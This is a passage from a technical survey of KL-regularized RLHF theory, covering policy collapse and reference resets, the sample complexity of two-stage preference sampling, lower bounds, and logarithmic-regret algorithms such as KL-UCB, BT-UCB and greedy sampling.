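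We can follow what happens next with a short calculation. Let u and v be the probabilities of the best and second response, each divided by the total probability of the worthless ones. With small steps, and ignoring the tiny difference in reward, u grows at a relative rate proportional to u and v at one proportional to v. It follows that 1/u − 1/v stays at its initial value of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, so u can't exceed 2/3. As the worthless responses disappear, the best one disappears with them. For ε = 0.0001, this gives:

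| Worthless responses, total | Best response | Second response | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 0.500 |
| 10% | 6.2% | 83.8% | 0.900 |
| 1% | 0.66% | 98.3% | 0.990 |
| 0.1% | 0.067% | 99.8% | 0.999 |

The learner now has to shift nearly all this probability from the second response to the best one, but the gradient for the best response is proportional to its own tiny probability. Huang and colleagues prove that for this ε, the best response's probability falls below one in 10 billion before the policy's reward settles within ε of the maximum. With a learning rate of 0.2, this takes at least 57 billion steps. In general, the worst coverage grows like exp(1/(4√ε)).

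A KL penalty toward the initial model doesn't prevent the collapse. The Gibbs policy itself must be within ε of the maximum reward, which requires η to be at least (log 4)/(3ε), or about 4,600 here. With η this large, even a ten-billion-fold drop in the best response's probability changes its penalized reward by only about 0.005, and the gradient again multiplies that change by the response's own probability.

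In this construction, the learner loses almost nothing by getting stuck, because a policy that always writes the second response is only 0.0003 below the maximum. The bound is also weak at ordinary accuracies. At ε = 0.01, it guarantees only that coverage improves from 6 to 1.7. Huang and colleagues simulated a version with a reward gap of 0.2, where a stuck learner loses more reward. In that version, the best response started with probability 1/16, and REINFORCE took 7,364 steps to reach a reward of 0.99.

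### Resetting the reference

The proposed remedy is to use a strong KL penalty and periodically replace the reference policy with the latest policy. As in older policy gradient analyses, t exact updates multiply the initial policy by exp(tηr), up to normalization. The best response becomes more likely at every reset, and the shortfall in reward after t updates is at most log(C_base)/(ηt), where C_base is the initial model's coverage.

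When solved exactly, t rounds of resetting the reference with penalty parameter η give the same policy as a fixed reference with parameter tη. Resetting changes only the path gradient steps take to that policy. When η is about 1, each target is close to its reference, and the learner can reach it before common responses displace rare ones. If each update is accurate enough, then for most prompts every policy along the way produces a best response at least half as often as the initial model did.

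In the simulation, resetting every 100 steps reduced the number of steps from 7,364 to 2,911, and resetting every 10 steps reduced it to 520. For policies with linear features, a simplified PPO with resets needs on the order of 1/ε³ steps instead of exponentially many. Huang and colleagues tested the method only on the small bandit, not on language models, but they note that DeepSeek and Kimi models already use resets in training.

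### Why both results hold

Kim and colleagues' learner fits each batch completely before it samples again, whereas REINFORCE takes one small step, and its next step depends on the distribution that results. Online DPO can be run either way, and the outcome depends on which is used. Huang and colleagues warn that online DPO with a fixed reference is prone to collapse because it has the same optimum as the penalized reward. Two methods with the same optimum can reach it differently, but in their construction one gradient step of the squared-loss version of online DPO, on fresh responses, does point in the same direction as a penalized REINFORCE step. If the learner instead minimizes the loss on a large batch, rare responses in the batch can still get the right scores, since the problem is convex for the policies that Kim and colleagues study.

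The two guarantees also apply to different penalty strengths. Kim and colleagues keep η fixed and need batches larger than C(R). In the collapse construction, η grows like 1/ε, and R grows with it. At η = 4,600, the optimal policy assigns almost no probability to the worthless responses, so λ is nearly zero and the coverage-improvement theorem requires an impractically large batch. The collapse theorem doesn't apply when η is too small for the penalized optimum to come within ε of the maximum reward.

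They disagree more directly about resets. Kim and colleagues advise against them because repeated resets push the policy past the Gibbs policy for the original penalty and toward always giving the highest-scoring response. In their experiments, REBEL, a method that regularizes toward the previous policy, peaked at 43.8% on AlpacaEval 2 in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version corrected to keep the original target continued to rise, reaching 44.1%. The differences are small, and the paper gives no error bars for them.

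Huang and colleagues want the highest reward, so they intend to move past that target. But a learner meant to reach the Gibbs policy for a particular η can also use resets, as long as it stops before passing it.

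## How the KL penalty cuts the number of comparisons, 2024

The guarantees for XPO, VPO and the algorithms of Xiong and colleagues all require about 1/ε² comparisons, the same rate as without a KL penalty. In the November 2024 paper that introduced the coverage coefficient D², Zhao and colleagues proved that about 1/ε comparisons are enough once ε is small, and that no algorithm can improve on this rate.

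They were the first to show this for contextual bandits and RLHF, but not the first to show it for any regularized objective. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, credit the first 1/ε rate to Tiapkin and colleagues' *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2023). That paper studies Markov decision processes, in which each action affects the situation the learner faces next. The number of samples it requires grows with the square of the number of situations, so its result doesn't carry over to language models, where every prompt is a new situation.

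### From linear to squared errors

Take a single prompt with true reward r. The learner has a fitted reward r̂ and uses its Gibbs policy π̂. Let Δ(a) = r̂(a) − r(a) be the error for response a. Earlier proofs dropped the negative KL term and started from

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π*[r − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r].

They then bounded the two errors separately. If C is the global coverage coefficient, each is at most C times the average size of the error on the reference policy's responses, so

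J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2C·√(E_ref[Δ²]).

After n labels, the mean squared error E_ref[Δ²] is about 1/n, ignoring log N. The bound therefore shrinks like C/√n, so reaching accuracy ε takes about C²/ε² labels.

Treating the errors separately ignores the fact that they nearly cancel when r̂ is close to r, because π̂ is then also close to π*. To keep the cancellation, we can move gradually from the true reward to the fitted one. Let r_s = r + sΔ for s between 0 and 1, and let π_s be the Gibbs policy for r_s, with normalizing constant Z_s. Then π_0 is the optimal policy π*, and π_1 is the learner's policy π̂.

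The shortfall of any policy is (1/η) times its KL from π*. For π_s, this gives

(1/η)·KL(π_s‖π*) = s·E_s[Δ] − (1/η)·log(Z_s/Z_0),

where E_s averages over the responses of π_s. As s grows, (1/η)·log Z_s rises at the rate E_s[Δ], and E_s[Δ] itself rises at the rate η·Var_s(Δ), where Var_s is the variance under π_s. The derivative of the right side is therefore

E_s[Δ] + s·η·Var_s(Δ) − E_s[Δ] = s·η·Var_s(Δ).

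The first-order terms cancel exactly. Adding up the changes from s = 0 to s = 1 gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = η·∫₀¹ s·Var_s(Δ) ds.

This equals η/2 times the variance of the error under some policy on the path. A variance is never larger than the mean square, so

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ η·E_s[Δ²] for some s between 0 and 1.

Zhao and colleagues derive this last bound with the mean value theorem and average it over prompts. The bound depends on the *squared* reward error, so halving the error cuts the bound to about a quarter.

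The three-response example with η = 2 shows the difference. Suppose the fitted rewards are 0%, 90% or 99% of the true ones.

| Fitted reward | Sum of the two average errors, taken separately | True shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for every response | 0.710 | 0.142 |
| 90% of the true reward | 0.098 | 0.0018 |
| 99% of the true reward | 0.010 | 0.000018 |

Between the last two rows, the reward errors shrink by a factor of ten and the shortfall by a factor of a hundred.

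The KL penalty reduces the number of comparisons needed because it makes the objective curved. Without a penalty, expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so the learner puts all the probability on the response that looks best. If two responses differ in reward by 0.01 and the learner ranks them wrongly, it loses the full 0.01, however small the error that caused the mistake. With the penalty, the objective curves downward around its maximum, where its slope is zero. A small reward error moves the policy only slightly away from that maximum, so the loss scales with the square of the error. Ji and colleagues estimate that the loss from failing to detect a reward difference of size Δ is about ηΔ² with a strong penalty and about Δ with a negligible one.

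Pinsker's inequality gave a similar result for the 2023 algorithm, but only if the comparisons determined the reward parameters equally well in every direction. The new bound requires accuracy only on average over a single policy's responses.

The constant that comparisons leave undetermined does no harm here, because adding it to Δ doesn't change the variance.

### Sampling in two stages

The learner can't sample from the policy π_s in the bound, because π_s depends on the true reward. Zhao and colleagues get around this by first finding a policy close enough to it:

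1. For m prompts, sample two responses each from the reference policy and have a labeler compare them.
2. Fit a reward r̂₀ by maximum likelihood, and compute its Gibbs policy π̂₀.
3. For n new prompts, sample both responses from π̂₀ and have a labeler compare them.
4. Refit the reward to all m + n comparisons, and return its Gibbs policy.

There is no exploration bonus. If rewards lie between 0 and B and the reward class has N members, the sizes are, up to constants,

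m = η²D²·e^B·log N and n = (η/ε)·e^B·log N.

The factor e^B appears, as in earlier bounds, because the logistic curve is flat at its ends. When labelers give numerical ratings instead of comparing responses, the factor is B².

The first stage only needs to estimate every response's reward to within 1/η, up to an additive constant. After m comparisons, the mean squared error on the reference policy's responses is about 1/m, ignoring factors of e^B and log N. On any single response, the squared error is at most D² times as large. Setting D²/m equal to 1/η² gives m = η²D², which does not depend on the final accuracy ε.

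An error of 1/η is small enough because the Gibbs policy multiplies probabilities by exp(η r). The rewards that define π̂₀ and π_s are each within 1/η of the true reward, so they differ by at most 2/η. After normalization, the probabilities the two policies give any response differ by a factor of at most e⁴, or about 55. So π̂₀ covers π_s up to a constant, however poorly the reference policy covers it.

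In the second stage, after n comparisons of responses from π̂₀, the mean squared error on those responses is about 1/n, so the shortfall is at most about 55·η/n. Reducing it to ε takes n of order η/ε, with no factor of D². Poor coverage therefore adds to the total count instead of multiplying it, because it raises only the number of comparisons needed to reach an accuracy of 1/η.

The refit in step 4 must use both the old and new comparisons. If the learner fitted only the second batch, the new reward could be badly wrong on responses that π̂₀ rarely generates, and the final policy might then favor those responses.

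If we ignore constant factors, e^B and log N, each stage takes 10,000 comparisons when η = 10, D² = 100 and ε = 0.001. The table compares this with the old bound for C² = 100 and with a squared-error analysis of a single batch from the reference policy.

| Analysis and data | Count | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Errors bounded separately, one batch from π_ref | C²/ε² | 100,000,000 |
| Squared error, one batch from π_ref | η·D²/ε | 1,000,000 |
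| Squared error, two stages | η²·D² + η/ε | 20,000 |

The squared error accounts for a factor of 100, and the second stage for a further factor of 50.

However, the omitted factors are large. The proof requires a first stage of at least 32·η²D²·e^B·log N comparisons. With B = 1 and a million candidate reward functions, that is about 12 million instead of 10,000. The coverage values are also optimistic, because a global coefficient of C = 10 means the reference policy gives every response a probability of at least 10%, so there can be at most ten responses.

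Nothing guarantees that D² is small. Ji and colleagues call the condition strict and note that the coefficient can be arbitrarily large. In the earlier example of a response with reference probability 1/10,000 and its own unknown reward, D² was 10,000. The first stage would then take a million comparisons at η = 10, a hundred times as many as the second. (Algorithms from 2025 remove the coverage condition by other means.)

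In exchange, the algorithm is simpler. It changes the sampling policy only once, far less often than the 2023 algorithms do. Zhao and colleagues point out that this suits human labeling. Developers already follow much the same procedure when they collect comparisons on a fine-tuned model, train on them, and then collect a second batch on the resulting model.

The experiments are small and use synthetic data. Prompts are random vectors in ten dimensions, and the reference policy chooses uniformly among five responses. When the two stages used equal numbers of comparisons, two-stage sampling had a much smaller shortfall than drawing the same total number from the reference policy alone. A uniform policy over five responses has excellent coverage, so the experiments support the claim about the second stage but don't show how well the first stage would work on language.

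### The lower bound and the threshold at 1/η

To show that no algorithm can do better, Zhao and colleagues construct a problem with M prompts and two responses to each. For each prompt, an independent coin flip decides which response is better by c. This gives 2^M possible reward functions, so log N is proportional to M. The reference policy gives both responses a probability of 50%.

What does a learner lose on a prompt if it can't tell which response is better? Keeping the probabilities at 50% costs

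(1/η)·log cosh(ηc/2),

where cosh(z) = (e^z + e^(−z))/2. When ηc is small, this is about ηc²/8. When ηc is large, it is close to c/2, the loss without a penalty. For η = 10 and c = 0.01, the loss is 0.000125 with the penalty and 0.005 without it.

Finding the better response takes about 1/c² comparisons per prompt, because a reward difference of c moves the win probability only about c/4 away from 50%. The hardest problem therefore has the smallest c for which not knowing the better response still causes a loss of ε. With a KL penalty, the loss is ηc²/8, and setting it equal to ε gives 1/c² = η/(8ε). Without the penalty, the loss is c/2, which gives 1/c² = 1/(4ε²). At η = 10 and ε = 0.001, that is about 1,250 comparisons per prompt with the penalty and 250,000 without it.

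The theorem covers both cases. For η above 4 and ε below 1/256, some problem requires at least on the order of

min( η·log N/ε, log N/ε² )

comparisons. The second stage of the algorithm matches the first of these terms, apart from e^B. The lower bound doesn't show that the first stage's η²D² is necessary.

The two terms are equal at ε = 1/η, so the fast rate begins only when ε is below about 1/η. (The proof switches cases at 1/(64η), but the constant does not matter here.) The upper bound changes at the same point, where the first stage's η²D² equals D²/ε², the form of the old bound.

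The threshold shrinks as the penalty weakens. At η = 10 (β = 0.1 in DPO's notation), it is 0.1. A response with a reward advantage of 0.1 wins 52.5% of duels, so the fast rate applies to improvements that developers might still care about. At η = 100, the threshold is 0.01, and a reward advantage of that size wins only 50.25% of duels, so most of the visible progress happens at the slow rate.

Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proves a single formula for both rates in Markov decision processes. The learner knows the rewards and can sample the outcome of any action in any situation. With K situation–action pairs and an effective horizon of H steps, it needs about

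K·H³/(ε·max{ε, 1/η})

samples, up to logarithmic factors. For H = 1, this has the same two regimes, which again meet at ε = 1/η. In simulations with H = 40, the shortfall fell roughly like 1/√N in the slow regime and 1/N in the fast one, where N is here the number of samples per pair. The fitted exponents were −0.53 and −1.01.

The threshold also limits how much the penalty helps developers who only want the highest reward. With A equally likely responses under the reference policy, the regularized optimum can fall short of the maximum reward by up to (log A)/η. Reducing that gap to ε requires η of about (log A)/ε, which is above 1/ε, so the learner is back in the slow regime and, as Liu notes, the 1/ε² rate returns. The penalty therefore saves comparisons only if the developer wants the regularized policy itself, because they trust the reference model or want varied output.

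The 2024 lower bound is weak for a single prompt because its log N comes entirely from the number of prompts. In that case it is only about η/ε samples, however many responses there are. Ji and colleagues raise this to ηK/ε for K responses, with numerical ratings as feedback. With a uniform reference policy and a strong penalty, every good policy stays near uniform, so a mistake of size Δ about one response's reward adds only about ηΔ²/K to the loss. They therefore make half of the responses uncertain at once, each slightly better or slightly worse than the rest, so that the small losses add up.

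### Results under other coverage conditions

Zhao and colleagues also analyze the algorithm under KL-ball coverage, which limits probability ratios only for policies within a certain KL of the reference. The intermediate policy π_s is a Gibbs policy for a reward between 0 and B, so its KL from the reference is at most 2ηB. If C_KL is the coverage coefficient of that ball, then

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ η·C_KL·E_ref[Δ²],

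and both stages need on the order of C_KL·(η/ε)·e^B·log N comparisons. The rate is still 1/ε, but coverage now multiplies it. With C_KL = 100 and the other values as before, that is a million comparisons per stage. The bound that Song and colleagues proved under the same condition implies about C_KL²/ε², or 10 billion.

The proof of this weaker result uses only the error on the reference policy's responses, so the second stage contributes nothing to the guarantee. KL-ball coverage doesn't ensure that the first stage estimates every reward to within 1/η. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether an additive bound is possible here.

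A learner with only old data can't run a second stage. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) reach the 1/ε rate offline in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* by lowering each estimated reward according to its uncertainty. Their algorithm needs the data to cover only the optimal policy. But they prove that some problems require at least about η·C·log N/ε samples, where C is the single-policy coverage coefficient. No offline method can therefore match the advantage of the second stage when ε is small.

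The same threshold appears offline. For S prompts with A responses each, *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the shortfall after n samples. The shortfall is about √(SAC/n) while n is below η²SAC, and about ηSAC/n after that. Both expressions equal 1/η when n = η²SAC. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* uses the forward KL instead of the reverse and also gives a 1/ε rate that reverts to 1/ε² when the penalty is weak.

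Some other penalties remove the dependence on coverage altogether. The reverse KL is one of a family of divergences that average f(π/π_ref) over the reference policy's responses, and it uses f(u) = u·log u. The curvature of f is 1/u, which is small where the policy writes a response much more often than the reference does, so a small reward error there can still move a lot of probability. If the curvature of f is at least some α > 0 everywhere, as it is for the chi-squared divergence, Zhao, Ji and colleagues show that about η·log N/(α·ε) samples from the reference policy are enough, whatever its coverage. Such a penalty strongly discourages the learner from raising the probability of a rare response very far, so it loses little by not knowing that response's reward. The penalty also changes the optimal policy, which makes less use of rare responses, including the good ones.

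## Logarithmic regret, 2025–2026

The 2024 results concern how many labels a learner needs to reach a good final policy. Regret is a stricter measure because it adds up the shortfall of every policy the learner uses along the way. In February 2025, Zhao and colleagues, largely the same team, proved that the KL penalty keeps regret logarithmic in the number of rounds, without any assumption about the reference policy's coverage.

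### Why √T seemed unavoidable

A shortfall of about 1/√t in round t adds up to about 2√T over T rounds, while a shortfall of about 1/t adds up to about log T. After 10,000 rounds the totals are about 200 and 9, and after a million they are about 2,000 and 14.

Without a KL penalty, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √T on every problem. Suppose two responses differ in reward by 1/√T. T labels are too few to tell reliably which is better, so the learner often prefers the wrong one and loses about 1/√T each time, for a total regret of order √T. Yue and colleagues' logarithmic bound from 2009 doesn't contradict this, because it depends on the gap between the best two options.

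With the KL penalty, the loss scales with the square of the error, so the same mistake adds only about η/T to the regret per round, or η in total. A logarithmic bound can therefore hold without depending on the gap.

### The KL-UCB algorithm

Zhao and colleagues' algorithm, KL-UCB, adapts the *upper confidence bound* method, in which a learner adds a bonus to each estimate that reflects how wrong it could be. The feedback is a noisy numerical rating of one response, not a comparison of two. Each round has five steps:

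1. A prompt x arrives, and the learner samples a response a from its current policy.
2. It observes the true reward r(x,a) plus random noise with mean zero.
3. It refits the reward by least squares, choosing the function R̂ in its class with the smallest total squared error on all ratings so far.
4. For every response, it computes the bonus b(x,a) = min{1, β·U(x,a)}. U is the uncertainty used to define the eluder dimension, and β² = 16·log(N·T/δ), where N is the number of candidate reward functions and δ the allowed probability of failure.
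5. It switches to the Gibbs policy for the optimistic reward, which is proportional to π_ref(a|x)·exp(η[R̂(x,a) + b(x,a)]).

(The theorem as printed gives β itself the value 16·log(N·T/δ), but the proof uses the square.)

An ordinary UCB learner always picks the response with the highest upper bound. KL-UCB only makes responses with higher bounds more likely, so it still samples widely when η is small.

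The bonus shrinks slowly. If the ratings of one response give no information about the others, U is about 1/√n for a response with n ratings. With a million candidate functions, a million rounds and δ = 0.05, β² is about 490. The bonus then stays at its maximum of 1 until the response has about 490 ratings, and takes about 49,000 ratings to fall to 0.1.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

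η·d·log(N·T/δ),

where d is the eluder dimension. For linear rewards, d itself grows like log T, so the bound contains log² T.

This implies a sample complexity of about η·d·log N/ε. Unlike the bound for the two-stage algorithm of 2024, the bound for KL-UCB does not depend on the coverage coefficient D², but its main term is larger by a factor of d. Ignoring log N and constants, KL-UCB needs about 100,000 labels when η = 10, d = 10 and ε = 0.001. The two-stage algorithm needs fewer labels if D² is 100, but about ten times as many if D² is 10,000.

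### How optimism makes the proof work

The proof has to bound the shortfall by an error that the learner's own data will reduce. For a single prompt, let Δ(a) = R̂(a) + b(a) − r(a) be the amount by which the optimistic reward exceeds the true reward.

First, Δ is never negative. With high probability, the squared errors of R̂ on past responses add up to at most β²/2 in every round. By the definition of U, the error on any other response is then at most β·U, provided that λ is at most β²/2. The bonus covers that error, so the optimistic reward is at least the true one for all responses at once. (This step needs realizability.)

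Next, the squared-error decomposition from 2024 shows that the shortfall is at most

η·s·E_s[Δ²] for some s between 0 and 1,

where E_s averages over the Gibbs policy for the reward r + sΔ. The learner doesn't sample from that policy and doesn't know s. In 2024, a first stage of sampling under the coverage condition solved this problem. KL-UCB instead relies on the sign of Δ. As s grows, s·E_s[Δ²] changes at the rate

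E_s[Δ²] + s·η·(E_s[Δ³] − E_s[Δ²]·E_s[Δ]).

The expression in brackets is the covariance of Δ² and Δ. When Δ is never negative, the two rise and fall together, so the covariance can't be negative either. The whole expression is therefore largest at s = 1, where the Gibbs policy is the one the learner actually uses:

J(π*) − J(π_t) ≤ η·E_{π_t}[Δ²].

Without optimism, this inequality can fail badly. In the three-response example with η = 10, suppose the learner rates A and B correctly but rates C, the best response, as worthless. Its Gibbs policy then writes C only 0.3% of the time, so the right side is just 0.033, while the true shortfall is 0.426. Because the learner rarely samples C, it gets little data with which to correct the mistake. If it instead overrated A by the same amount, it would write A 87% of the time and soon collect enough ratings to correct the error.

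Since R̂ exceeds r by at most b, Δ is at most 2b, and each round's shortfall is at most 4η times the average of b². By definition, the values of U², capped at 1, add up to at most d over all rounds. Summing the shortfalls therefore gives a regret of at most about 4η·β²·d = 64·η·d·log(N·T/δ), plus a term for the difference between the average response and the one sampled. The older proofs dropped the KL terms and summed the bonuses instead of their squares, which gives about 2β·√(dT).

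These constants matter in practice. With η = d = 10 and the same N, T and δ as before, the regret bound is about 196,000, an average of about 0.2 per round over a million rounds. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so this is a weak guarantee for so many labels.

### From ratings to comparisons

Zhao and colleagues chose numerical ratings because newer applications often provide them, for example by automatically marking a mathematical answer right or wrong. They wrote that known techniques for dueling bandits would readily extend the result to comparisons. Later in 2025, Wu and colleagues obtained logarithmic regret from comparisons without a bonus, but their bound has a factor exponential in η.

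Wang and colleagues removed that factor in September 2026 with an algorithm called BT-UCB. It draws the first response from the Gibbs policy for the fitted reward, with no bonus added, then chooses the second response whose difference in reward from the first is most uncertain. The main policy and the enhancer in the 2023 algorithm have similar roles.

The proof doesn't need optimism. Hoeffding's lemma bounds the shortfall by η/8 times the square of the error's range, which is the gap between the largest and smallest values of r − R̂ over all responses to the prompt. Some opponent's error must differ from the first response's error by at least half this range, because the first response's error can't be closer than that to both ends. The learner's uncertainty about the opponent it picks is at least as large as this difference. A large shortfall therefore requires an informative comparison,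 and the eluder dimension limits how often that can happen.

BT-UCB is harder to use on a language model than this argument implies. Picking the opponent means searching every possible response for the most uncertain one. That response may be gibberish, because its quality doesn't count toward the regret and BT-UCB has no KL limit like the enhancer's.

### How close the bounds are to the best possible

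In March 2026, Ji and colleagues studied how much of this regret is unavoidable when there is a single prompt with K responses, each response has its own unknown reward, and feedback comes as numerical ratings. Here d and log N can both be of order K·log T, so the general theorem gives a bound of η·K²·log² T. They proved a bound of η·K·log² T for a version of KL-UCB that averages each response's n ratings and adds a bonus of √(2·log(TK/δ)/n).

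The improved bound comes from adding up the shortfall in each round, which is at most of order η times the average of 1/n(a), where n(a) is the number of times the learner has tried response a. Successive trials of one response contribute 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is about log T, so K responses contribute about K·log T. The bonus adds the second factor of log T.

The shortfall averages over the whole policy, but only the response that the learner samples gets another trial. The usual tool for bounding such differences, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, allows an error of order √T, which is far larger than a logarithmic bound. Ji and colleagues instead use Freedman's inequality, which depends on the variance of the terms. That variance shrinks as the counts grow.

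Ji and colleagues also proved that every algorithm has a regret of at least order η·K·log(T/(η²K)) on some problem, as long as η is at most √(T/K). After t rounds, a learner can't yet detect reward differences of about √(K/t), which adds about η·K/t to the regret in the next round. Summing these terms over all rounds gives the logarithm. The proof is difficult because it needs one problem that stays hard throughout, even as the undetectable difference shrinks. They therefore draw the rewards from a continuous interval, which contains pairs that are hard to separate at every scale.

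The upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of log T. Ji and colleagues conjecture that this factor comes from requiring the guarantee to hold with high probability instead of on average.

When there are many possible responses, the logarithmic bound takes many rounds to become useful. The reference policy is at most η/8 below the optimum, so never leaving it gives a regret of at most η·T/8. With constants set to one and K = 1,000 responses, η·K·log T is smaller than this only after about 91,000 rounds, whatever the value of η. For language, K counts every possible response, so any useful guarantee has to come from a reward class that generalizes.

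### When the penalty is weak

Once η exceeds √(T/K), the penalty has almost no effect and regret returns to about √(KT), the rate for ordinary bandits. Ji and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds here too, up to logarithmic factors. For a fixed η, regret switches from this rate to the logarithmic one after about t = η²K rounds, when the undetectable difference √(K/t) falls to 1/η. The fast rate for sample complexity begins at the same threshold.

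The simulations used four responses, a million rounds and values of η from 5 to 500, plus a run without a penalty. For each η, they measured the worst regret over a range of reward gaps. Without a penalty, regret grew like √T. With a penalty, its growth slowed over time, especially for smaller η. The formula predicts this change in growth after about 100 rounds at η = 5, 40,000 at η = 100, and a million, the end of the run, at η = 500.

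For general reward classes, Wang and colleagues combine the two regimes into one bound, both for KL-UCB and for BT-UCB:

min{η·d, √(d·T)},

up to logarithmic factors. The two terms are equal at η = √(T/d). With d = 10 and T = 100,000, that is η = 100, or β = 0.01 in DPO's notation. At η = 10 the first term is 100 and the second 1,000, so the penalty reduces the bound tenfold.

The omitted logarithms lower this crossover because log(N·T/δ) multiplies the first term, but only its square root multiplies the second. With a million candidate functions and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 28, and the crossover drops from 100 to about 19. The DPO experiments of Xiong and colleagues used η = 10, which is still below 19 if rewards range from 0 to 1.

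### Low regret and high reward

Regularized regret compares the learner with the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized reward. Ji and colleagues point out that an algorithm with logarithmic regularized regret may still have high ordinary regret, which compares it with the highest reward available. The three-response example shows how large the difference can be. Its best response, C, has a reward of 1.

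| η | Expected reward of the best penalized policy | Reward forgone per response | Reward forgone over 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.336 | 0.664 | 6,600 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.490 | 4,900 |
| 5 | 0.893 | 0.107 | 1,070 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 70 |
| 20 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.5 |

A learner that played the policy maximizing KL-penalized reward in every round would have zero regularized regret. At η = 2, it would still forgo 4,900 units of reward, compared with a value of about 55 for η·K·log T.

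The reward forgone also depends on how often the reference policy generates the best response, C. If it generated C once in 10,000 responses instead of once in ten, and A correspondingly more often, the best penalized policy at η = 10 would have an expected reward of 0.52. The reward forgone would rise from 0.007 to 0.48.

Zhao and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that nearly all practical RLHF optimizes the penalized objective. Training without a penalty is less stable and can weaken abilities the model acquired earlier.

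This is a good answer when developers want the regularized policy itself, but a weaker one when they use the penalty only to guard against errors in the fitted reward. The regret formula uses the true reward, which has no such errors, so these developers would want to relax the penalty as their estimate improves. Developers also tend to judge the finished model by its win rate, which includes no KL term.

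Zhao and colleagues also suggest that their result helps explain why RLHF needs so little data. They cite chatbots trained on fewer than 100,000 samples, and large gains for a 52-billion-parameter Claude model and for DeepSeek-R1 from tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps. But these models had already learned most of what they needed in pretraining, which would make them quick to train with or without the KL penalty.

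### Other divergences

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) showed in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* that logarithmic regret holds for any *strongly convex* penalty, not just KL. A strongly convex penalty curves upward at least as fast as some fixed quadratic. Their win probabilities allow cycles, and they measure a policy's shortfall X against the opponent that does best against it. Strong convexity keeps the policy and this opponent within a distance of about √(ηX). An estimation error of size e matters in proportion to that distance, so X is at most about √(ηX)·e plus a term of order e². Solving for X gives a bound of about (η + 1)·e², with the same squared error as before.

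For d features, the regret is of order η·d⁴·(log T)²/C_min, with no factor exponential in η. C_min measures how well a known exploration policy covers the least explored feature direction. It is at most 1/d, so d⁴/C_min is at least d⁵, which is 100,000 for ten features.

This result doesn't cover the forward KL, whose curvature vanishes where the policy produces a response much more often than the reference does. The optimal policy is also different under the forward KL. It is proportional to π_ref(a)/(λ − r(a)), where the constant λ exceeds the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-response example at η = 10, this policy produces the worthless response A with probability 6.9%, compared with 0.03% under the reverse KL. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* therefore proves its 1/ε rate without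 strong convexity. The proof covers fixed datasets of numerical ratings, so it leaves open whether an online learner with comparisons can achieve logarithmic regret under the forward KL.

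## Greedy sampling, with and without a reward function

KL-UCB explores uncertain responses by adding a bonus, and BT-UCB does so through its choice of opponent. In October 2025, Wu and colleagues proved that a learner can achieve logarithmic regret without either. Their greedy algorithm samples the first response from the Gibbs policy for the current reward estimate and the second from the reference policy.

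In an ordinary bandit problem, greedy sampling can fail badly because the learner always picks the response it estimates to be best. If the best response happens to lose its first few comparisons, the learner stops trying it and never corrects its estimate. With a KL penalty, the learner still gives some probability to every response that the reference policy can produce.

### How far the optimum can move

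When rewards lie between 0 and 1, exp(η r(a)) lies between 1 and e^η. The normalizing constant Z is an average of such numbers, so it lies in the same range. For every reward function that the learner might fit, the ratio

π(a)/π_ref(a) = exp(η r(a))/Z

is therefore between e^(−η) and e^η. Any two Gibbs policies are within a factor e^η of the reference policy, so they are within e^(2η) of each other. They can come close to this limit on a rare response, if one estimate gives it a reward of 1 and everything else 0, and the other estimate does the reverse.

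If the reference policy produces a certain response once in 100 attempts, then at η = 1 the learner still produces it at least 0.37% of the time, however badly it underrates the response. At η = 10, this minimum falls to once in 2.2 million attempts.

This limit also makes greedy learning work on a fixed dataset. Without a penalty, greedy learning from old data can fail however much of it there is, as Zhu and colleagues showed. With the penalty, data that covers the reference policy also covers every policy the learner could choose, up to a power of e^η. Wu and colleagues prove that

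6η·e^(2η+1)·C·log(N/δ)/ε

comparisons are enough, where C measures how well the dataset covers pairs of reference responses, and N and δ have the same meaning as before. If the pairs come from the reference policy itself, C is 1. With a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 200,000 comparisons at η = 1 and 1.3 × 10¹⁴ at η = 10.

### Logarithmic regret without the eluder dimension

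For online learning under the Bradley–Terry model, the proof of Wu and colleagues gives a regret of order

η·e^(2η)·d·log(N·T/δ),

where d is the eluder dimension. (Their theorem shows only a factor of e^η, because they were mainly interested in the growth with T.) In September 2026, Wang and colleagues analyzed the same algorithm and replaced d with log T. Their bound is of order

η·e^(2η)·log T·log(N·T/δ).

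The proof has three steps. Let Δ(a) be the error in the fitted reward of response a at round t. The squared-error decomposition of 2024 bounds the shortfall by η times the mean square of Δ under some Gibbs policy π′ between the learner's policy and the optimal one. Comparisons don't determine a constant added to all rewards, so the proof first shifts Δ to average zero over the reference policy's responses. The shortfall is then at most η·S_t, where

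S_t = E[(Δ(a¹) − Δ(a²))²], with a¹ from π′ and a² from π_ref.

The second step relates S_t to the data. Maximum likelihood keeps the errors on past comparisons small: if we average the same squared difference over the pairs that each earlier policy could have produced and add up the t − 1 results, the total is at most 24e²·log(2NT³/δ). Those pairs came from earlier Gibbs policies instead of π′. But no response is more than e^(2η) times as likely under π′ as under any of them, so S_t is at most e^(2η) times each of the t − 1 terms, and hence at most e^(2η) times their average:

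S_t ≤ 24·e^(2+2η)·log(2NT³/δ)/(t − 1).

The last step adds these bounds over all rounds. The sum of 1/(t − 1) is at most 1 + log T, which gives the result.

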